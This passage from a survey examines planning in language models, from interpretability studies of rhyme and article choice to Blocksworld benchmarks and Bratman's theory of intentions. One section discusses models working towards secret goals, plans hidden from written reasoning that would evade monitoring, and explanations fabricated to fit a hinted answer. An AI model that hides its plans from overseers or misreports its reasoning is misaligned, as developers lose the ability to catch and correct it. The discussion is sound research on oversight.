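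The first causal evidence of planning in a language model came from a study of rhyming couplets. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised until the last word and then looked for a rhyme. To check, they broke its activations, the numbers it computes internally, down into *features*. A single activation is hard to interpret because it often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers can train an auxiliary network to redescribe the activations as a much larger set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each tends to respond to one concept. Researchers can then trace which features contributed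 to a word, and turn any of them up or down.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model ended the line with "green", even though it didn't rhyme. Making this change at any token other than the line break had no effect.

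The feature for "rabbit" also influenced the words before it. It activated features associated with comparisons, which made the word "like" more likely, and the version that ends in "habit" contains no comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". (A poem about a bot named Claude came out less well. The bot "tried to be helpful and green".)

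This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning, but it comes from only one model and a small number of poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model failed to plan the others or their method missed the features. Maar and colleagues add that other researchers cannot reproduce the results, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights.

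### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Hanna and Ameisen therefore used open models, five from the Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, or weights. In one task, a model had to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Of the 458 sentences, 105 needed "an" and the rest needed "a".

Every model did well when the answer was "a". This is weak evidence of planning, because "a" is far more common in English and a model can guess it without predicting the noun. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle two did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

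Being unable to work out the later word does not fully explain why the smaller models failed. In a similar task, a model read that there were 2 cats and 1 went away, and had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number left. Small models could do the subtraction, but they made errors such as writing "are" before "1".

Features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", just before the article. When the researchers set such features to zero in examples a model had got right, its probability of choosing the correct article fell. When they multiplied the features by five in examples it had got wrong, that probability rose sharply. Both effects appeared almost entirely in the cases that needed "an", where the model has to depart from its default of "a". Boosting random features did not help.

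The boost also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Without intervention, far fewer planning features were active when these models chose the wrong article than when they chose the right one.

The feature for "accountant" seems to raise the probability of "an" largely through separate features for choosing an article, rather than directly because the two words often appear together. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" feature while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker.

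Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. The paper's reply is that this is much less plausible for "is" and "1" in the counting task. That is reasonable, but in both tasks the planned word immediately follows the word it affects, so the plan is very short.

Language models also plan in some cases but not others. In Spanish, where the article has to match the noun's gender, no model used "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that needed it, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, in the cases where planning most reduces their training errors. The Sokoban network's planning is more general, because it uses the same weights to extend a path anywhere on the board.

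### Do open models write towards a rhyme?

A couplet requires a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Features for the sound of the rhyme were active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed these features and boosted those for a different sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

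The researchers found little sign that the models planned backward, choosing earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. They removed the last word from second lines written with and without the intervention, then had the model fill it in while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines, so the lines written under the intervention were no better at leading up to it. The models seemed to write most of the line with little planning and look back for the rhyme as the end approached. There were a few exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that could produce the whole phrase "in the night".

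Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They changed the planned rhyme by adding a *steering vector* to the activations at a single token. To switch from words like "sing" to words like "light", they calculated

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

where each x̄ is the average activation at the end of first lines with that rhyme. For a first line ending in "wing", the model Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the steering vector, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

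To test for backward planning, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to complete the remaining text. Someone who sees only "Soaring above bathed in a golden" might guess "light". If a model prepared for its rhyme while writing the second line, it should often recover a word with the right sound even without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

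The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, so the rest of the second line had less chance to affect the result. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but it may also detect something besides planning. First lines that end in "-ight" are probably often about night and light, so the steering vector could change the subject of the poem as well as its rhyme. A line about moonlight is likely to end in "night" whether or not the model planned that ending. Both studies found more planning in larger models, and together they suggest that backward planning in couplets exists but is weak in most models of this size.

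### Information that models store but don't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated where models store the coming rhyme while they write a poem. They tested models with up to 70 billion parameters from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Probes at the line break could predict the rhyme, more clearly in the larger models of each family. In ordinary text, probes for a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words. The models therefore seem to store this information because the poem has to rhyme.

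The researchers then tested whether the models used it. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the second run into the first, and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". One successful line ended "hoped that someone would appear". They used five pairs of lines and took 20 samples for each. When they copied all layers at once, the new rhyme appeared this often:

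| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Copying its best single layer there produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of samples, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48 to 78 per cent. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of lines. The other models also encoded the rhyme at the line break, but they used the word "fright" itself when they wrote the rhyming word.

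Ma and Rui traced the difference to five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Changing any one head alone had no measurable effect, but changing what all five carried from the rhyme word produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the full effect.

Size alone does not explain which models do this. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also works in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, while Llama does not rely on the line break even at 70 billion parameters.

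A model that uses the rhyme word from the first line could still be planning, since "fright" might influence its word choices from early in the second line. Ma and Rui counted only the rhymes, so their experiment doesn't test this. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line. This fits the late preparation that Hanna and Ameisen describe. Ma and Rui also warn that copied activations might influence a model only because someone inserted them, so even the result for Gemma-3-27B doesn't show what the model relies on when nobody intervenes.

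### A means to an end, or a good prediction?

Choosing "an" for the sake of "accountant" sounds like taking a means to an end. But a system that only wanted to predict the next word would have to consider the noun as well. If the noun comes straight after the article, then

$$P(\text{an}) = \sum_{w} P(w)$$

where the sum covers every noun w that begins with a vowel sound. Suppose a writer would choose "accountant" 60 per cent of the time, "auditor" 10 per cent and "bookkeeper" 30 per cent. The best prediction is then "an" with a probability of 70 per cent. A secretary taking dictation could guess "an" in the same way, without caring whether the speaker says "accountant".

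Butlin does not count this kind of look-ahead as agency, because it serves only to predict the next word, not to influence later inputs.

Hanna and Ameisen's results with deliberately wrong words also favour the predictive reading. In the counting task, small models gave the correct number even after the wrong verb. The 14-billion and 32-billion models were much better at choosing the verb to suit the number, but after a wrong verb they often changed the number to suit the verb. A system that chose "is" as a means of giving the right number should not give up the number so easily. One that has learned to make neighbouring words agree would do exactly this. (A person would go back and correct the verb, which the model cannot do.)

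The case against Butlin's verdict is stronger in the poem example. Nobody has written the second line yet, so there is no correct next word to predict. When Claude writes "like a starving", it makes room for "rabbit", and those words become part of its next input, so its look-ahead influences its later inputs. The mechanism also works for targets that no sensible prediction would suggest, such as "green" after a line that ends in "light". It seems to be a fairly general way of finding words that lead to a given ending, which is closer to how R-Max uses its model than to reciting a memorised phrase.

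Butlin could reply that a model can influence its later inputs without having the function of doing so, and that pre-training does not supply this function. The reply is strong for models that have only been pre-trained. Pre-training alone can evidently produce the mechanism, since Maar and colleagues found these effects in such models too, and Hanna and Ameisen found that pre-trained models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an" than the versions trained to follow instructions.

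This objection is weaker for Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models trained further after pre-training. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model which wrongly predicts "a" in pre-training still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own answers, the model would have to continue from its mistake. Training could then favour "an" partly because of what it makes possible next. That would be the sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin requires.

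Maar and colleagues found more planning in models trained to follow instructions, but this training often includes imitation as well as reinforcement learning. A better test would compare the same model immediately before and after reinforcement learning to see whether planned words gained influence over the words leading up to them.

In the poem, the experiments show something that resembles the backward half of the Sokoban network's search, which works back from target to box. Claude had two possible endings available, but even these experiments do not show full look-ahead, in which it would have worked out a line for each ending and compared them.

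### Plans that don't appear in the written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what the models are trying to do. Hanna and Ameisen note that reading this reasoning has let researchers catch models working towards secret goals. A model that could make the same plans without writing them down would be harder to catch.

A model's account of how it produced an answer can be wrong even when it has no reason to deceive. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the total, and the other works out that the last digit is 5. But when they asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate how long their answers would be before writing them. Most of the estimates bore little relation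 to the actual length, although probes could predict that length from the models' activations.

A more serious problem is reasoning that a model writes to support an answer it already has. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write an explanation that leads to it. Maar and colleagues treat this as the same kind of planning as in the couplet, with the answer corresponding to the rhyme and the explanation to the words before it.

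The results from Ma and Rui suggest that a model might not store the answer as a plan. The hint remains in the prompt, so the model could go back to it at every step, as Llama goes back to "fright". Researchers could test this by blocking the model's access to the hint once it has begun to write. The model's explanation would mislead a reader whether the model stored the answer or kept going back to the hint.

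The latent plans in these experiments are short, from the next word to a line of verse, and Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3. A model would probably have more trouble carrying out a plan with many interdependent steps without writing some of it down. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model works through a long problem than of whether it had an answer in mind from the start. The models tested are much weaker than the best models of 2026, and planning generally increased with size, so the experiments cannot show how much a current model could plan without writing anything down.

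Developers could look for plans in the activations instead. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that reasoning models represent their future behaviours separately, and that these representations are a better target for changing what the models do. A probe that only detects such a representation could raise false alarms if the model never uses it. Before relying on a probe, developers would need to run the test that the animal probe failed, by checking that changing the representation changes what the model does later.

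## Solving unfamiliar planning problems in words

The latent plans that researchers have found in language models extend no further than the end of a line of verse. Most useful plans are longer, and a model can work on them by writing out its reasoning. Researchers often test how well models do this with problems from *classical planning*, a much older branch of AI. These problems have exact rules, so a program can check every step of an answer.

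### What a planning problem is

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a set of facts. Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and *effects*, the facts it adds and removes. An action a is possible in state s if s contains all of its preconditions, and it leads to the state

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

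where del(a) is the set of facts it removes and add(a) the set it adds. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing every fact in the goal.

In *Blocksworld*, the best-known example, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another block, or unstack one from the block below. It can't move a block that has another on top. Suppose C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is A on B and B on C.

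| Action | Why it is possible | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | The hand is empty and nothing is on C | The hand holds C |
| 2. Put C down | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3. Pick up B | The hand is empty and nothing is on B | The hand holds B |
| 4. Stack B on C | The hand holds B and nothing is on C | B is on C |
| 5. Pick up A | The hand is empty and nothing is on A | The hand holds A |
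| 6. Stack A on B | The hand holds A and nothing is on B | A is on B, and B is on C |

Suppose block C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Working on one half of the goal at a time can go wrong. Stacking B on C straight away buries A under both blocks. Clearing A and stacking it on B first means taking A off again to move B. C has to go on the table first, although that isn't part of the goal, and then B can go on C and A on B.

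The problem description contains a complete model of the environment, as the route finder's map does, so these problems test whether a system can use a model but not whether it can learn one.

### Derived or remembered?

A language model's training data probably includes many Blocksworld solutions, so the model might produce a correct plan from memory. To address this, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues included a disguised version of Blocksworld in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests. *Mystery Blocksworld* replaces the names of actions and facts with unrelated words but keeps the logic the same. For example, "unstack" becomes "feast" and "on top of" becomes "craves". The first step of the plan above is now to feast C from A, which is possible only if C craves A. Another version uses random strings instead of words.

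Early models solved very few disguised problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of 600, and a version trained to follow instructions solved seven. GPT-4 later solved 26 of 600 when the disguise used misleading words and 12 when it used random strings. *PlanBench* concluded that any success on ordinary Blocksworld more likely came from pattern matching than from reasoning.

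*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes an especially clear case of recall. Researchers trained a language model to produce plans and then gave it disguised Blocksworld problems, which it had not seen in training. None of its plans was valid. It tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions instead of the ones the new rules allowed.

But a model can fail a disguised problem even if it didn't solve the plain version from memory. A good chess player might blunder if someone renamed the pieces after days of the week. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed Blocksworld predicates a few at a time, leaving the possible plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with the original names to 40 per cent with all of them replaced, as the model wrote more malformed and impossible actions. Some of that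 drop may come from difficulty keeping track of strange words. Success on disguised problems is therefore more informative than failure, provided the model hasn't recognised the original problem.

### What reasoning models changed

In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a *reasoning model* trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of plain Blocksworld problems, 52.8 per cent of those disguised with misleading words and 37.3 per cent of those disguised with random strings. The best ordinary model in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) solved 62.6 per cent of the plain problems. The same paper reports that Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 disguised problems about 300 times as fast as o1-preview.

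A model can solve many more problems when it reasons in writing. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes without reasoning and 92 with a low level of it. Several Claude models solved very few mazes with or without reasoning, so allowing a model to reason is not enough by itself.

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied what happens inside QwQ-32B, an open model, as it reasons. The model solved 96 per cent of four-block problems but only about a third under the standard disguise. Across 15 different disguises, its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent, and it did worst when the new words had misleading connections to each other, such as "open" and "close". Meaningless names do not guarantee that a problem is unfamiliar. When the names were random strings, the model recognised Blocksworld and wrote about 2,000 tokens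 of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000.

Under the other disguises, the model's internal representation of each action changed as it reasoned. The representation of whatever word stood for "pick up", for example, became more like those for the same action under other names. To test whether this change affected accuracy, the researchers took representations from late in successful attempts and added them early in new ones. Accuracy improved by up to 10 percentage points for some disguises, though the average gain was smaller. Random vectors also helped when added to early layers, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings, but in later layers the model's own refined representations helped more. This is modest evidence that the model works out what each action does from the rules.

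The strongest models now compete with classical planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and package delivery. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes on a single processor core. The current version of the study includes a model from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro:

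| System | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The disguises used random strings, and Gemini's written reasoning shows that it still recognised four of the eight domains. But recognition does not seem to explain its success. In the four domains it never identified, it solved 141 plain problems and 134 disguised ones. In the four it did identify, it solved 104 and 97. If it had relied mainly on remembered solutions, it should have lost far more in the domains it didn't recognise. (It might have recognised some without writing so.)

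Gemini led overall, but its advantage also varied widely between domains. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, where the strongest classical planner in the table solved 30, but only 16 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, where that planner solved 31. The language models also used far more computing power than the classical planners.

### Using a method instead of searching

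A model can produce a new plan without recalling it or comparing alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solves Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This method solves any Blocksworld problem, including the three-block one above, without a search. The model still has to work out which blocks are in the way and what each move does, so it is not just repeating a memorised plan. But the method does not involve comparing courses of action, so it is not look-ahead as defined earlier.

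Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested the limits of such methods by asking Gemini 3 Pro to build a tower from blocks buried in other towers. When each tower contained only one of the required blocks, the model could dig them out one by one, and it found the shortest possible plan for some problems with over 100 required blocks. It also found shortest plans when they described the problem as changes to an abstract graph, although it began to fail on smaller problems than it did with blocks.

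The researchers then put two required blocks in each tower, so that the order in which the model dug them out affected the length of the plan. The model solved about as many problems as before, roughly 58 per cent, but its plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. The share of problems it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21 to 10 per cent. (The 21 per cent is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that plans for the easier problems track the optimum perfectly.) The longer plans suggest that the model relies on a method that works well when parts of the goal are independent and less well when they interact. Bohnet and colleagues report that classical planners failed on many of these problems, but they gave the planners only 60 seconds.

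### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple argued that reasoning models have a more basic limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
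- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to change places.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds of model solved nothing. As reasoning models approached that level, they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

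In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiments were at fault. The researchers had scored models as failing some River Crossing problems that had no solution, since a boat for three cannot take six or more pairs across under these rules. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

Lawsen's second objection is that some answers are too long for the models to write out in full. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they usually got it right.

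The first objection is decisive for the impossible puzzles, but the second explains less than it seems to. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, and in an informal replication one model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short. Small errors could also add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, and never corrects a mistake, would complete eight disks 77 per cent of the time but 12 disks less than 2 per cent of the time.

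The programming test does not show that the models can plan either. Tower of Hanoi has a standard solution that appears in many programming courses, and a model could write it from memory. Success or failure at the puzzle is weak evidence about planning, because someone who knows the solution only has to carry it out accurately.

Lawsen's explanation fits Checker Jumping less well. Swapping ten red checkers with ten blue ones takes only 120 moves, so the length of the answer is unlikely to be the problem. The Apple results are therefore reasonable evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable on longer puzzles, but weak evidence of a permanent limit. GPT-5, released that August, produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of the lift problems in Corrêa and colleagues' study.

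### Why plans go wrong

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 small open models on 1,040 questions of eight kinds to find out which parts of planning are difficult for them. A statistical analysis of the answers suggested two separate abilities. One is judging single actions, for example whether the hand can pick up A now and what would happen if it did. The other is judging what any plan could or must involve. In the three-block problem, for example, every plan has the hand holding C at some point, because A is stuck until C moves.

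Larger models with longer written reasoning were better at judging single actions, but hardly any better at judging what was possible overall. The analysis that fitted best multiplied the chances of success at each ability. A model with a 95 per cent chance on the first and a 20 per cent chance on the second would answer correctly only 19 per cent of the time, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the best current models may not show the same pattern.

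A model can also lose track of the current state partway through a plan. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested this with agents that kept a written record of their surroundings and updated it after every action. In one task, an agent moved objects between rooms and containers. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with the smallest number of things to track, but never with four times as many.

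The researchers compared each agent's record with the true state at every step. In 71 to 78 per cent of the failed runs near the point of collapse, the record became seriously wrong before the agent tried its first impossible action, typically two steps earlier. The impossible action came first in no more than 3 per cent. An agent that was wrong about where things were could well choose impossible actions, but the order of events doesn't prove that the bad record caused the failure, because a harder task might damage both the record and the choice of action. The researchers could test this by correcting the record during a run and observing whether the agent recovered.

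A model trained to write forecasts may not learn to make accurate ones. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to describe what would happen if it followed its plan and to estimate its chance of success. When they added this training only in the final stages, the model learned to write convincing forecasts that were often wrong. The researchers call this the *format-capability gap*.

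They got better results by first training the model on many records of agents at work, with summaries of what happened next inserted before the actions. Later, in reinforcement learning, they rewarded it for accurate estimates:

$$R = I - (q - I)^2$$

Here q is the model's estimate of its chance of success, and I is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the model fails after estimating 90 per cent, R is −0.81, but if it fails after estimating 20 per cent, R is only −0.04. A second reward depended on whether events it had predicted took place. The full method beat other training methods on search and mathematics tasks. This doesn't establish that the model acts on its forecasts. Researchers could check by reversing the forecasts, as in the test suggested earlier for chess networks.

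### The model and the software around it

If models lose track of things, software can keep track for them. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) uses the term *harness* for the software that runs a model in a loop with tools. The harness carries out the model's requests, and it can also store information and control the input the model receives at each step.

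Adding more software to an agent doesn't always help. Salman and colleagues compared two complete agent systems on 100 tasks. The more elaborate one completed 31 and the simpler one 25, a difference that could be due to chance. On a smaller set of tasks measured in more detail, both completed the same share, but the elaborate system took about three times as long. Huang and colleagues gave models files to record the states they had visited, the dead ends they had met and the options that remained. Of the eight models that could use the files, seven did no better than with ordinary written reasoning.

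### Whose plan is it?

A harness can also do some of the planning. In *Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026), the task is to find the best tool for a user's request among thousands. A fine-tuned language model predicts what a tool would return, how useful the result would be, and how likely the tool is to fail. A separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does, and uses these predictions to explore possible calls without making them.

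Here the language model only predicts outcomes, and the search program relies on those predictions to compare courses of action. Looking ahead requires both, so it is most accurate to say that the whole system plans, just as we credit planning to AlphaZero and not to its network or its search alone. This also fits Dung's framework if an agency profile describes the system as people run it.

Anyone can attach a search program to a language model so that the combined system can compare plans, but this doesn't turn the model itself into a planner. The model is unchanged, and the system loses the ability to compare plans if someone removes the program. To find out which abilities the model would keep in other settings, researchers can run the same model in different harnesses and different models in the same harness.

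A harness can also help a model without doing any of the planning. A person solving a puzzle may need a notebook to keep track of what she has tried, but she still decides what to try next.

The language model might instead work out what problem a request poses, state it formally, and pass it to Fast Downward, a classical planner that finds the plan. If the model writes a new search program for an unfamiliar problem and runs it, the plan still comes from the program. But the model deserves more credit for the plan than in *Lookahead-R*, because it can write another such program wherever it has the tools to run one.

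## Long tasks and keeping to a plan

Dung holds that the longer a system can plan in advance, the higher it scores for planning. This suggests a single scale, but planning can be long in several ways. A system might work out consequences far ahead, complete tasks that take a long time, or keep to one plan for a long time. For example, someone who pays into a pension for thirty years keeps to one plan throughout, but may have worked out the consequences in one afternoon.

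### Plans as commitments

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) sets out a theory of keeping to plans. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to fly to Lisbon on Friday. Her plan is *partial*, because she hasn't yet decided how to get to the airport. It is *hierarchical*, because she will choose between the train and a taxi in order to catch the flight, and can change her mind about the taxi without giving up the trip. It is also *stable*, because she doesn't reconsider the trip every morning, although she would if the airline went on strike.

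Bratman argues that plans have to meet rational requirements that desires do not. A person can want to be in Lisbon on Friday night and also want to be at home, but she can't rationally plan to do both, because her plans have to be consistent with each other and with what she believes. They also need *means-end coherence*, which means that she has to fill in the missing steps in time. If she still intends to fly on Friday but never settles how to reach the airport, she has failed as a planner, however much she wants to go.

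A plan also saves her some thinking. If a friend offers her a concert ticket for Friday night, she can turn it down without comparing the concert with Lisbon, because her plan already rules it out. Bratman thinks people need plans partly because they have limited time to deliberate and partly because plans let people coordinate. A friend in Lisbon can book a table for Friday only if her decision to go is likely to last until then.

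None of this needs a distant goal, since a plan for the next ten minutes can be just as firm. The part of Dung's definition that requires decisions to depend on one another comes closest to Bratman's idea, but it doesn't mention stability.

### Sub-policies with a stopping rule

Reinforcement learning has a rough counterpart to such plans, called an *option*. Sutton, Precup and Singh defined it in 1999 as having a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when to stop. "Get ground coffee" could be an option for the coffee robot. It can start when the beans are whole, its policy is to keep choosing "grind", and it stops when the beans are ground.

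The robot can then treat the option as one action. If the grinder jams one time in ten and γ is 0.9, the discounted chance of ending up with ground beans is:

$$0.9(0.9) + 0.9^2(0.1)(0.9) + 0.9^3(0.1)^2(0.9) + \dots = \frac{0.81}{0.91} \approx 0.89$$

Each term is the chance that the grinder first works on that attempt, discounted for the number of steps taken. Having ground beans is worth 9, so the option is worth about 8.0. A search through single actions must go four steps deep to reach 7.96. With the option, the robot gets the exact value by looking three choices ahead (get ground coffee, brew, serve), because the option already allows for any number of jams. The number of steps in a search is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead a system plans, unless we also know how much each step covers.

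An option is like one of Bratman's plans in that the robot does not choose again until the option stops. But an option already has a complete policy for the states it might meet, whereas the woman going to Lisbon can decide about the taxi later. The theory also includes no reason to continue an option just because it has started. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that a system that stops an option whenever switching has a higher value does at least as well as one that always finishes its options. This assumes that the values are correct and that checking them takes no time or computation.

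### One decision or many?

If a system should always be ready to switch, an extended project might be just a long series of choices about what to do now. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this the *proximal* conception. On this view, a person spends half a day assembling furniture because finishing it seems like the best option at each moment. On the *distal* conception, which the paper associates with Bratman, she can decide now what to do later, and that intention persists without her re-evaluating it at every step.

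The paper tests the two views on the case of someone who has to do something unpleasant before Friday. She can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the risk that something will get in the way keeps growing. Psychological studies cited in the paper suggest that people can plan to act early in the week and then do so. The paper considers three possible explanations from reinforcement learning: acting early shows that the task wasn't so unpleasant after all, she calculates the growing risk, or she simulates acting early and stores the steps as a unit. It finds none of them satisfactory, because they treat memory only as a source of information. A person who resists temptation also has to remember what she intends and stay committed to it.

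To illustrate the disagreement, suppose the task is worth 10 to her, and the effort subtracts 3 on an ordinary day or 5 when she is tired. Each day she waits brings a 10 per cent risk that she won't be able to do it. On Monday she is tired, so acting now is worth 5. If she expects to feel normal tomorrow, waiting is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so she waits. If she is tired again on Tuesday and makes the same prediction, she waits again.

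Someone who had decided on Sunday and kept to her decision would have done the task on Monday. But a system that chose afresh each day could also have done it on Monday if it had learned that it was always tired, because waiting would then be worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. So the proximal view can explain why people act early when they predict their own moods accurately. It has more difficulty explaining why someone who expects tomorrow to be easier still keeps to her plan.

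One might object that she is being irrational, since deciding to do something on Monday can't make Monday the better day. Bratman answers that we should judge the general habit of not reopening decisions rather than each case. A habit that occasionally makes someone act on the wrong day may still serve her better than reconsidering whenever she is tired.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a paper for the same conference, makes a different objection to Bratman. It says he claims that an intention ends deliberation before planning begins and turns a person's thoughts from ends to means. The paper defines planning as using a model to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. On this definition, planning is part of deliberation, and a person chooses means and ends together. For instance, the woman may choose Lisbon over Madrid because the flights are cheaper.

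This is a good objection to any theory on which people settle on their goals before considering how to achieve them. But it doesn't address the stability of plans. Once her simulations have favoured Lisbon, something still has to determine whether she runs them again on Tuesday. The paper relies on experiments like the two-step task, which show that people consider later stages when they make a first choice. These experiments don't show whether people would keep to that choice if they had several days to change their minds.

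The two conceptions can be hard to tell apart in artificial systems. An engineer could store the decision "do it on Monday" in a robot's memory and train the robot to follow stored decisions unless something important changes. The robot would make a new choice at every step, but its current state would include its earlier decision. Language-model agents already work somewhat like this, because the plans they write stay in the text they continue from.

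### When to think again

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured how much commitment to a plan is useful. Their simulated agent moved around a grid where holes appeared and disappeared, and scored points by reaching holes in time. A *bold* agent finished each plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step.

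When planning took time and the grid changed slowly, the bold agent did better because the cautious one lost time reconsidering its plan. When the grid changed quickly, the cautious agent did better because it noticed sooner that a hole had gone or that a better one had appeared. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and reconsidering takes as long as a step. If nothing changes, the cautious agent takes about twice as long to get there, but if the hole disappears after the first step, the bold agent wastes the next nine. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered when certain events occurred, such as the disappearance of their target, which avoids much of the needless reconsidering and much of the time spent heading for holes that have gone.

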